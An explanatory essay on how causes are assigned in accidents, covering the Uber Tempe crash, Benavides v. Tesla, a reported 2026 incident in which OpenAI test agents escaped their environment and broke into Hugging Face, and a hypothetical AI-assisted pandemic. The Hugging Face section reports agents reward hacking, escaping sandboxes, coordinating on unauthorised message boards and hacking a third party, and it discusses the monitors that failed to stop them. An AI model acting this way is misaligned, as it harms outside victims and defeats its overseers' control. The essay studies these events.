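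Negligent homicide, the original charge, requires proof that the defendant caused a death, but endangerment in Arizona requires only that the defendant recklessly put another person at substantial risk. The conviction therefore did not establish that Vasquez caused Herzberg's death. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, so no civil jury compared the company's role with Vasquez's in their case.

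The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* argues that a human operator can similarly protect an automated system and the company behind it by absorbing the blame when the system fails. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which many people attributed to operator error although the control room had given the operators misleading information. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to handle a situation they had little practice in.

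The Tempe case fits one of the two parts of Elish's idea much better than the other. The nearest human did take most of the formal blame. She was the only person prosecutors charged, and the Board named her failure as the probable cause.

The idea also requires the human to have had limited control, and the evidence for that is mixed. Uber had disabled the braking that might have covered for Vasquez, removed her colleague, and given her a job that people do badly. The alarm came a fifth of a second before the impact, too late to help. But she could have braked at any time, the road was lit, and nothing blocked her view of Herzberg. A pilot struggling with contradictory instruments is in a much worse position than an operator who isn't looking. It seems fair to blame Vasquez, though not her alone.

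Blaming the operator did not shield Uber from all criticism either. Most of the Board's analysis concerns the company. TTNews' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture* reports that the Board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, opened the meeting on the crash by saying that the actions of both system and operator "were symptoms of a deeper problem". Someone who read only the first sentence of the probable-cause statement would have missed this.

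### The case against a single root cause

Many safety researchers think it is a mistake in principle to look for one underlying cause. The physician Richard Cook argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* that hospitals, power stations and similar systems have so many defences that an accident requires several faults at once, none sufficient alone. He concluded that picking out a "root cause" is fundamentally wrong and reflects a social need to blame something specific. Cook's faults are much like Mackie's INUS conditions, and the Tempe crash, in which several safeguards were missing, illustrates them well.

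Sidney Dekker similarly argues in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* that a root cause is the place where investigators stopped looking, and that they should begin with the operator's error. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, goes further in *Engineering a Safer World* and replaces the chain of causes with a hierarchy of control, in which regulators constrain companies, companies constrain operators and engineers, and those people constrain the machine. An investigator following Leveson would ask why each level failed to keep the one below it safe, and would have no reason to single out one level as the cause.

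In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel examined eight accident investigation manuals and found that each relied on assumptions about how accidents happen. Investigators who follow a manual tend to find the kinds of cause they are instructed to look for, and then to recommend fixing those.

Highway investigators have long looked for driver error. The NTSB told the Senate, in testimony about the Tempe crash, that human error was directly linked to the large majority of road deaths. The Board's criticism of Uber also depended on what its investigators were looking for. They used a four-part framework from aviation, called a safety management system, and found Uber deficient in all four parts. An investigator who looks for organisational weaknesses after a fatal accident will usually find some. The Board did not show that companies testing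 without such accidents had stronger safety cultures, which is the comparison Hesslow would have wanted.

Defenders of root causes reply that an investigation has to stop somewhere. Uber's weak safety culture had causes too, such as the competition to build self-driving cars, and those had causes in turn. The psychologist James Reason, who did much to interest investigators in organisations, came to worry that they were going too far back. The most remote conditions also exist in many systems that don't have accidents, and managers can't change them. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, observed that people tracing an accident backwards tend to stop at something familiar, something abnormal, or something with a known remedy. In a later study, Lundberg and his colleagues interviewed 22 Swedish investigators and found that many investigations stopped at causes with a practical remedy,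 in line with Collingwood's control principle.

A stopping rule justifies leaving the oxygen and the Big Bang out of an accident report, but it gives no reason to rank the factors that remain. The Board named Vasquez's failure as the probable cause even though it had traced the crash back through her to Uber's management and the state government, so a lack of time or evidence can't explain the choice.

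Investigators could end their inquiry at the same point without singling out one condition as the cause. Canada's Transportation Safety Board, for example, publishes its findings on causes and contributing factors under a single heading. The NTSB has less freedom because Congress requires it to determine a probable cause, though it could name several. It is hard to say how much the label "probable cause" matters in practice. The NTSB's recommendations would probably have been the same without it, but newspapers are more likely to repeat the label than any other part of the 2019 report.

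### A jury divides the responsibility

A civil jury can instead divide responsibility into percentages. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury in Florida assigned Tesla 33% of the liability for a crash in Key Largo on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving his Model S on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside it. She died and he was badly injured.

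McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate before the trial, so Tesla was the only defendant. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

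The percentages compare the parties' fault and determine what each owes, but they can't measure how much of the crash each party caused. Under Florida's standard instructions, jurors first decide whether a defect was a "legal cause" of the harm, which includes a version of the but-for test. Tesla argued that the alleged defect failed this test because McGee had his foot on the accelerator and no car of the time would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. Once jurors accept that the crash depended on both the driver and the defect, removing either one would have prevented the whole crash, so there is no fact about which of them produced 33% of it.

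That is still more informative than naming a single cause. The jury could hold the distracted driver mainly responsible and make the manufacturer pay, whereas the NTSB had to list its criticism of Uber under "contributing" factors. But a jury can divide responsibility only among the parties the lawyers put before it, much as Carro and Lagnado's participants could rate only the parties on their list.

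The drivers' different roles also affect any comparison of the two crashes. McGee was a customer driving his own car, while Vasquez was an employee paid to supervise a prototype. If a jury had heard a claim against Uber, it might well have assigned the company more than a third of the blame, since Uber designed Vasquez's job as well as the software, but this is only a guess.

In August 2025 Tesla's lawyers asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to throw out the Florida verdict. She refused in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supported" it, and Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026 business groups and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed briefs supporting Tesla, as did the attorney general of Florida, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash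 verdict*, the states want the court to overturn the judgment or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as undecided in August 2026.

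## The 2026 Hugging Face break-in and its rival causes

In both fatal car crashes a person was at the wheel, so investigators and jurors could weigh that person's conduct against the company's. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, though nobody had told them to. Some people have since named the agents as the cause, others the company that built them, and others the haste of the whole AI industry.

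OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had built the agents and was running tens of thousands of them in ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It intended each agent to work alone, in an environment cut off from the internet. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents made contact on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

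About 95% of the agents involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The technical report that OpenAI published in August says that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The same report shows that the trouble had started two months earlier:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
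|---|---|
| 8 May | During training, an agent with a task it can't do without the internet tries to break out of its environment and fails |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and around this time an internal team notices an agent doing so and using the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
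| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests after making repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to the agents, and they connect them with Hugging Face |
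| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down the last running version of the experimental model's family |

### What OpenAI named

OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in "primarily as a security issue" and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The two descriptions are compatible, but they suggest different repairs. The first leads engineers to look for flaws in their software, and the second leads them to look at how they trained the model.

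OpenAI's main account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calls the agents' attempts to cheat "a primary driver" of the incident. OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, and a model sometimes earns the reward in a way the developers didn't intend. Researchers call this reward hacking. In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received the reward, which reinforced the behavior. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found that this kind of cheating had become more common over a training run that contributed to the experimental model.

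OpenAI called the agents' tendency to keep trying "another key driver". Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also listed the unauthorised communication itself and the agents' readiness to adopt one another's goals as drivers.

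OpenAI discussed its own omissions only after describing the models' behaviour. It had run this test without the safeguards that protect its customers, and it had been slow to pass on early warnings and act on them. In the technical report, it summed up the misaligned behaviour as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That list leaves out the staff who let the tests continue.

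"Rare" may well be right, since OpenAI reviewed millions of runs, but "unexpected" is harder to accept. On 8 May an agent with an impossible task kept going until it attacked its environment, and within a week other agents were exchanging notes. All three ingredients had appeared in OpenAI's own training runs two months before the break-in, although the people in charge of security may not have known about them.

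METR interpreted the agents' motive differently than OpenAI did. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers ExploitGym required, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had found each answer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anybody. On METR's reading, cheating still played a part in the break-in, but locking away the answers might not have prevented it.

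### Management decisions and the word "rogue"

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, point instead to what OpenAI's staff knew and decided between 26 May, when a team first saw the agents misbehaving, and 29 July, when the company shut down the last of the models. Staff saw the messages in May and did not stop the experiments, let the run continue after the alert in June, and restarted the tests in July two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. Nguyen and colleagues add that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes.

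They argue that an AI system has no intent and that its outputs result from people's decisions. They therefore reject the words "rogue", "autonomous" and "misaligned" and prefer "AI model hazards", by which they mean ordinary safeguard failures for which a company can be held accountable. They warn that investigators who start from the model's behaviour "risk building the company's defense for it". The language they object to has reached Congress, where METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at a Senate hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

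Their chronology agrees with OpenAI's report on almost every point, and journalists drew similar conclusions from it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stressed that OpenAI learned of the break-in a week late because its monitoring was inadequate.

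Nguyen and colleagues make the June decision look worse than it was. Their entry for 27 June mentions 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages, but those are METR's counts from the board that agents started on 8 July. The staff who let the run continue in June were probably looking at something much smaller. Nguyen and colleagues also say that nothing suggests the agents could not be controlled. OpenAI could certainly have switched them off, but it tried to contain them on 5 and 6 July, and they were back on the internet by 8 July.

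California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says that OpenAI's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). In the complaint, the state also accuses the company of misleading the public about how unsafe its products are.

Foreseeability matters to liability but not to the but-for test, because an event can depend on a decision whose results nobody could have predicted. The evidence of foreseeability here is mixed. The main points in OpenAI's favor come from its own account, published almost three months before the suit. The agents used previously unknown flaws, and the leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand what the agents' messages meant. In California's favor, agents had reached the internet in May, and one had already used somebody else's exposed account details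 to search Hugging Face for a file. OpenAI does not say whether anybody noticed that search at the time.

### Haste and the unsolved problem of alignment

Some commentators look beyond OpenAI to a structural cause that also involves its rivals. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, complains in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that nobody has a clear plan for managing the risks of these systems and "yet we are rushing ahead".

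The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trouble lies in the models. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), he objects that OpenAI treats the problem as "mostly prosaic". He also worries that when OpenAI describes the safeguards around its products as reducing misalignment, it is confusing relief of the symptoms with a cure. If a model behaves well only because of the instructions and checks around it, anyone who runs it without them gets the old behaviour back, which is roughly what happened in July.

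There is some evidence for a cause that AI companies have in common. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that in May METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI acted against their users' intentions, in some cases escaping from test environments or faking results. How OpenAI is managed doesn't explain why other companies' agents misbehave, so the training methods that all four companies use are a better candidate for the cause. But those methods don't explain why OpenAI's agents got as far as Hugging Face's servers.

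The case for competitive pressure as a cause is weaker. It would be relevant if a company without rivals would have stopped the run on 27 June, or would have monitored its internal tests as closely as its products. Both are plausible, but OpenAI has published nothing about why staff let the run continue, and nobody can observe how the industry would have behaved without competition.

### Running the counterfactuals

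Accident investigators usually have to imagine what would have happened under different conditions, but AI researchers can sometimes run the model again and see. After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how readily a model attacks systems outside its task while it works on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that giving the model the surrounding software and standing instructions that customers get could reduce its tendency to compromise other systems by a factor of more than 100.

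METR counted 700 attackers. If each had been 100 times less likely to join in, we would expect about seven. There might have been fewer, because many agents joined after reading what others had written. But a handful could still have done damage, since individual agents made several of the discoveries that the rest used. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and says only that the tendency "can" drop that far, so the average reduction may be smaller.

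OpenAI had a reason for leaving some safeguards off. ExploitGym measures what a model is capable of, and the filters that protect customers would have flagged the test as dangerous. OpenAI had less reason to leave out the instructions to stay within bounds, which presumably would have interfered less with the measurement.

OpenAI has a monitoring system that reads the reasoning models write out as they work and alerts staff to signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI says the system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is for the late August version, which the company had improved using what it learned from the investigation, so the July version might have done worse.

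An alarm also helps only if somebody acts on it. A different monitoring tool did raise an alarm on 27 June, and staff correctly traced it to ExploitGym and let the run continue. Monitoring therefore passes the but-for test only if we imagine the staff responding differently. OpenAI seems to have drawn the same lesson, because it now expects staff to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

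The attack depended more clearly on the decision to resume testing on 7 July. If OpenAI had kept the tests switched off, the agents that attacked Hugging Face would not have been running. A short pause might only have delayed the attack, though, since the repairs of 5 and 6 July held for about two days.

Some factors pass the test although nobody calls them the cause. The agents would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face if they had known that OpenAI's scorer didn't check their methods. But the obvious remedy would be to tell agents that cheating works, which nobody wants to do. Hugging Face's security flaws and the account details its users had left exposed also pass the test. Commentators have mostly treated these as background, perhaps because they don't want to blame the victim.

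Most of these factors belong in the same bracket of Mackie's formula, and removing any one of them would probably have prevented the break-in, so OpenAI's figures can't rank them. "More than 100 times" measures how well one remedy works, not how much the missing safeguards contributed. It can't be compared on a common scale with a day's warning or a decision to stop the tests.

The evidence does favour particular answers once somebody chooses a comparison, as Hesslow recommended:

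- **Why these agents and not others in the same test?** Mostly because of their tasks, which no model had solved. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the message board. Neither group had the customers' safeguards, so the missing safeguards can't explain the difference.
- **Why in a test and not in a product?** Here the safeguards are the best answer. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack and is also on sale to the public, so its training alone can't explain the difference.
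- **Why did the agents get so far after so many warnings?** This compares what OpenAI did with what a more cautious company would have done, and the answer is its response to the warnings.
- **Why do agents from several companies cheat?** The answer must be something that the companies share, such as training by reward.

### What each speaker can change

People who name a cause here also have different things to lose and different means of acting. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for developers, adds another candidate cause in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that outside testers usually see a model just before its release, too late to catch incidents that arise earlier in development. It wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

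| Speaker | Cause | Remedy that follows | What is at stake for the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cheating and persistence, then missing safeguards and slow escalation | Retrain the models, monitor internal tests, strengthen security | Lawsuits and stricter regulation |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Management decisions | Investigate and penalise the company | Whether regulators adopt their framing |
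| California | Poor security practices | Court action against the company | Its case, if the attack was unforeseeable |
| Marcus | Industry's haste | Plan for the risks before going further | His standing as a critic |
| Mowshowitz | Models that remain misaligned | Fix the models as well as the checks around them | His earlier warnings about OpenAI |
| Apollo Research | Outside testing that comes too late | Evaluators inside companies | Work that it hopes to do |

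The pattern fits fairly well with Collingwood's principle that people name the condition they can do something about. OpenAI can retrain a model, and a state attorney general can sue the company. Marcus and Mowshowitz are the exceptions, since they can do little about the industry or the models except persuade their readers. Harding and colleagues' emphasis on the audience explains their choices better.

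A company's interest in the answer affects how much weight its unsupported statements deserve, though it doesn't make them wrong. Some of the best evidence against OpenAI comes from OpenAI. The company had strong reason not to mention that a team noticed the agents in May or that staff let the run continue in June, so we can be fairly confident that both happened. Its descriptions of the incident as rare and unexpected deserve more caution, because they would help it in court.

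The remedies are mostly compatible. A company can retrain its models while a court decides what it owes. The accounts differ in emphasis and over what counts as an excuse. If officials accept that "rogue" agents caused the break-in, OpenAI looks like another of the agents' victims, which is what Nguyen and colleagues fear. OpenAI has not presented itself that way. It wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and that its models' behaviour fell well short of what it wants.

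### What METR was allowed to look for

Nguyen and colleagues point out that almost everything publicly known about the incident comes from OpenAI's report, METR's report, a Hugging Face blog post, and a conference talk by OpenAI's security researchers. Of these three organisations, only METR was neither the attacker's developer nor the victim.

METR and OpenAI agreed beforehand on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they worked together, how they reasoned, and whether they hid their actions. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for repair. It also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the warnings in May.

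An inquiry with this scope could find causes only in what the agents did and thought. It could not conclude that management was at fault, however strong the evidence, or that a particular training run had taught the agents to cheat. METR said this openly in its report, and its findings about the agents are valuable. But a reader who finds a detailed account of hundreds of agents plotting, and hardly a word about the people supervising them, may think the report found that the cause lay with the agents. By contrast, the NTSB investigators who studied the Uber crash could follow the evidence from the operator to the company and the state.

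The inquiry had other limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of agents' runs, many millions of words long. They could not run the experimental model, which OpenAI had locked away. They had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions, but it admits it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

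In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) called the details of the incident scary and the limits of the investigation "terrifying". A commenter on LessWrong's copy of METR's report wanted either OpenAI to give a neutral party "NTSB-level access" and editorial independence, or legislators to force companies to accept investigations after serious incidents.

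On 28 July, a month before its report appeared, METR had itself proposed a fuller kind of investigation for such incidents. According to The Decoder, it wants companies to log incidents systematically and submit the most serious ones to deeper investigations that independent researchers would lead or review. Investigators would establish what happened and then look for the root cause, asking whether they could trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the company's planned countermeasures would deal with it. METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

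To answer these questions, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough inquiries, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes. An ablation test is a but-for test run as an experiment. If OpenAI retrained the experimental model without the exercises that rewarded cheating, and the new version stayed within bounds, we would know that the break-in depended on those exercises. The test would be expensive because it repeats some of the training, but crash investigators have no equivalent.

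Such experiments could show that many factors mattered, but that would not make any one of them the root cause, for the reasons critics of the root-cause idea gave in the Uber case. METR's proposal also starts from the model's "motives" and works outwards, the order Nguyen and colleagues object to. Interviews with staff could serve both approaches, provided the investigators are allowed to ask why nobody stopped the run.

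### Blaming the earliest mistake

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, define an incident as an event in which the use of an AI agent directly or indirectly causes harm, and they divide the possible causes into three kinds. System factors concern how developers built and trained the agent, contextual factors concern the situation it was in, and cognitive factors concern errors in its reasoning. In the Hugging Face case, the training that rewarded cheating is a system factor, the impossible tasks and the other agents' messages are contextual factors, and the false assumption about the scorer is a cognitive factor.

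This checklist is useful partly because it prompts investigators to ask for the right records, such as logs of the agent's actions and documentation of how it was built. But the decision on 27 June to let the run continue doesn't fit easily into any of the three kinds, because people watching the agents made it. Ezell and colleagues also mention that aviation and healthcare collect reports of near misses as well as accidents. The events of May were near misses, and a working reporting system might have alerted OpenAI's leaders to them before July.

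Other researchers have tried to get software to find the cause. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Shaokun Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies teams of AI agents that fail at a task and proposes an exact rule for assigning blame. Under this rule, the blame falls on the earliest step where replacing the agent's action with the correct one would have led the team to succeed, and on the agent that took that step.

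This is the but-for test with a rule for choosing the earliest step when several pass. The rule gives a single answer, which Mackie's analysis does not, but it is a convention. Someone looking for the team's last chance to recover would choose the latest step, and the record would support that choice equally well.

Software applied even this clear rule poorly. Zhang and colleagues collected records of failures from 127 multi-agent systems and had people mark the decisive mistake in each. Their best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time. For the exact step, the best method was right 14.2% of the time, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Language models have since improved a great deal and would probably score higher now. But the Hugging Face records are far longer, and METR found in 2026 that its AI assistants still made errors in reading them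 that went unnoticed for some time.

A perfect reader would face a different difficulty, because the rule assumes that correcting one agent can change the outcome. The agent that started the message board most of the attackers used seems an obvious candidate, but if it had behaved perfectly, another agent would very likely have taken its place. A different agent had set up another board about five hours earlier, and more than a thousand others with the same abilities were working on similar problems.

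Suppose any 50 of the 1,200 agents could have carried out the attack. Correcting any one agent would still leave 1,199, more than enough for the attack. No single agent's step passes the test, so under the rule no agent is to blame, although they carried out the attack together. The agents are in the position of Smith and Jones, whose chief had other gang members ready to commit the crime.

The obvious fix is to apply the rule to something larger than an agent. Nearly all of the attackers ran on the same model, with the same missing safeguards, so one change to the model or its setup would have altered hundreds of them at once. Only OpenAI's steps then pass the test, and which of them is the cause under the rule depends on where the record begins. If it begins on 7 July, the cause is the decision to resume testing. If it begins in late May, the cause is probably the failure to act when a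 team first noticed the messages. If it also covers the months of training, the cause may be the first time that OpenAI's software rewarded an agent for copying the answer.

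## If an attacker uses an AI to start a pandemic

The Hugging Face break-in had no human attacker to name as the cause. When a person deliberately uses an AI to do harm, that person is the obvious cause. For example, a man who wants to kill strangers might ask a chatbot for help, follow its advice and release a disease that spreads around the world.

The main candidates for the cause are the attacker, the company that released the chatbot, the lack of safeguards that would have made the chatbot refuse, and public-health defences too weak to contain the outbreak. If the attacker could not have succeeded without the chatbot's advice, better safeguards would have blocked it, and a better-prepared health system would have stopped the disease while it was still local, then all four pass the but-for test and belong in the same bracket of Mackie's formula.

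On Hesslow's account, which condition we select as the cause depends on the comparison we make. The chatbot's advice explains why this man succeeded when others with the same aim had failed. The missing safeguards explain why this chatbot helped him when a rival company's had refused. The state of the defences explains why the outbreak became a pandemic when earlier ones died out. But most people would probably name the attacker as the cause before anyone specified a comparison.

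### Free and deliberate acts

Hart and Honoré explained judgements like this with a principle separate from the one about abnormality. They held that the search for a cause stops at a "free deliberate and informed" act by somebody who exploits a situation that an earlier event created. Summers, who calls this the choice principle, quotes their example. A throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken, which catches fire. The flames are about to go out when B, who has nothing to do with A, deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré thought that B caused the forest fire and A did not. If a light breeze had revived the flames instead, they would have said that A caused it, although A did the same thing in both cases.

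Hart and Honoré held that a voluntary act can be the cause even if it was natural and probable in the circumstances. By this principle, the attacker's act would be the cause of the pandemic even if a hundred other people were trying to do the same.

Summers reports an experiment on the forest fire by the psychologist John McClure and his colleagues, in which participants gave more causal importance to a person who fanned the flames than to a wind that did. Later studies found that people prefer voluntary causes to physical ones, even when both make the outcome equally probable. These results support only part of the principle, because they compare people with natural events. The pandemic involves two human parties, the attacker and the developer, and in Carro and Lagnado's bank story the user's deliberate order did not reduce the careless developer to a background condition.

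Hart and Honoré also changed their minds about what counts as deliberate. In 1959 they required the person to intend the result that followed. In their second edition, in 1985, they called this a mistake and required only that he treat the situation as an opportunity. The difference could matter if an attacker means to make one town ill and starts a pandemic. His act would end the search for a cause under the 1985 wording, but it might not under the 1959 wording, because he never intended a pandemic.

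Summers describes a possible reason why people stop tracing causes back when they reach a deliberate act. People tend to judge intentional acts to be more robust than unintentional ones, meaning more likely to have led to the same result if other conditions had been different. A determined arsonist who finds one door locked will try another, whereas a stray spark starts a fire only if it happens to land on something flammable. If this is the explanation, people should be less inclined to stop at an attacker who could not have succeeded without the chatbot, because his success depended on a condition that somebody else supplied.

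### Intervening acts in law

In law, the principle takes the form of the doctrine of the intervening act. A court first applies the but-for test to the defendant's conduct, then considers whether a later event relieves the defendant of liability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* lists the conditions under which a later human act does so. The later actor must make a real causal difference to the harm and be highly culpable, usually because he intended it. He must be a responsible agent, which excludes young children and the insane. He must also act without being coerced and from a motive that the earlier party did not supply.

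The imagined attacker seems to meet all of these conditions, so the developer would have a strong defence. *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others* describes this as close to the view of the ordinary person, who would hold the mugger responsible rather than somebody remote and merely careless. It adds that defendants can usually also argue that they had no duty to protect people from harm.

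The doctrine has an exception for intentional acts that the earlier party had a duty to prevent. In *Kush v. City of Buffalo* (1983), decided by the New York Court of Appeals, two 15-year-olds with summer jobs at a high school had taken chemicals from an unlocked laboratory while the adults were on a coffee break. They dropped the chemicals into some bushes to collect later. An eight-year-old who often played there found them, and they exploded and burned him. The school board argued that the theft was an intentional act that came between its carelessness and the injury. The court agreed that such acts generally end the earlier party's liability but held the board liable anyway, because the theft was "itself the foreseeable harm that shapes the duty imposed". The board had a duty to keep children from taking the chemicals, and that duty would be worthless if a theft excused the board from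 it.

The court distinguished this from cases in which a school or summer camp had only a general duty to supervise children, such as one in which a child blinded another with a plant stalk during play. In those cases the duty was not connected to any particular danger on the property.

Other courts have reached similar results. Under the California rule, as quoted by the legal research service Alexi, another person's act, even a criminal one, does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because that act was likely. The rule comes from *Vesely v. Sager* (1971), in which a bar kept serving a customer who then drove away drunk and injured someone.

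A British case shows that what we call the cause can depend on why we ask. An unknown person opened the tap of a company's diesel tank, and the oil ran into a river. The company argued that the vandal had caused the pollution, but the House of Lords upheld its conviction in 1998 because vandalism is an ordinary fact of life that the company should have allowed for. Lord Hoffmann compared the case to the theft of a car radio. At the thief's trial, the thief caused the loss, and he can't plead that the owner was careless. But after the third theft in a year, the owner's wife may say it was her husband's fault. Both answers are right, so a court has to work out which question the law requires it to answer.

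The closest precedent for such an attack is probably the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army laboratory. The widow of the first victim, Robert Stevens, sued the federal government. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), the Supreme Court of Florida held that a laboratory handling such dangerous materials has a duty to the public to take reasonable care against their theft and release. The government settled in 2011 for $2.5 million without admitting liability. Under the court's reasoning, an institution that failed to keep a deliberate killer from getting what he needed may still be responsible for the deaths.

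### What would change the verdict on the developer

If the developer had no duty to guard against biological attacks, it would be no more legally connected to the pandemic than the shop that sold the attacker his computer. If it had such a duty, the exception in *Kush* applies and the attacker's crime does not excuse the developer.

There is a good argument that large AI companies can foresee an attacker using their models to start a pandemic, since they test the models for this danger and train them to refuse such requests. In *Kush*, the court treated the school's own regulations requiring staff to keep the laboratory locked as evidence that the school had recognised the risk. A court could treat a developer's published safety policy the same way. That might tempt companies to write vaguer policies, which is one reason to require detailed ones by law.

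But some facts would favour the developer, most importantly that the attacker could have obtained the same help elsewhere. Lipton argues that a factor is a cause only if it significantly increased the likelihood of the harm. He applies this to a case in which somebody carelessly left a lift shaft open and a boy tricked a visitor into stepping into it. Hart and Honoré would say that the boy's act breaks the causal connection between the carelessness and the injury. Lipton thinks the open shaft was a cause if the boy only took advantage of an irresistible opportunity, but not if he was determined to hurt the visitor and would almost certainly have found some other way. By the same reasoning, a chatbot would not be a cause of the pandemic if it only repeated what was in any library and the attacker had already read it.

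The developer's knowledge matters too, although it makes no physical difference. Lipton discusses someone who leaves a small fire burning before a hurricane blows it into a large one. If she did not know the hurricane was coming, we would not normally say that she caused the destruction, but we would if she had heard a reliable forecast. Lipton's explanation is that we judge how likely the harm was against a background of normal conditions, and that this background also includes any abnormal event the person foresaw. A developer whose own tests had shown that its model could help an attacker is like the woman who had heard the forecast.

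How the attacker got past the safeguards could also change the verdict. If a simple trick was enough, the developer resembles the owner of the unlocked laboratory. If the attacker had to spend months defeating good safeguards, or stole the model from a well-guarded computer, the developer may have taken all the care the law requires and so not be liable. A model that anyone can download is a harder case, because another person might remove its safeguards and pass it on. Two deliberate acts would then separate the developer from the pandemic, though the developer could probably have foreseen the first, since people routinely remove safeguards from downloadable models.

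Finally, suppose the chatbot had spent months agreeing with a lonely man that humanity deserved to die. It would then have helped supply his motive, and his act would no longer meet the conditions for an intervening act. His act would also fail those conditions if he were so deluded that a court would not consider him a responsible agent.

Weak public-health defences differ from the other candidates because the health authorities only failed to stop the disease and did not help the attacker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anglo-American law usually imposes no liability for failing to prevent a harm, with exceptions for people who have a special status, have undertaken to help, or have created the danger themselves. The developer created part of the danger by releasing the model, but the authorities did not. An inquiry meant to prevent the next pandemic might still put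 weak defences first, because better defences would help against any attacker and against natural outbreaks, much as better nutrition protects Woodward's patient against every infection.

### Raine v. OpenAI

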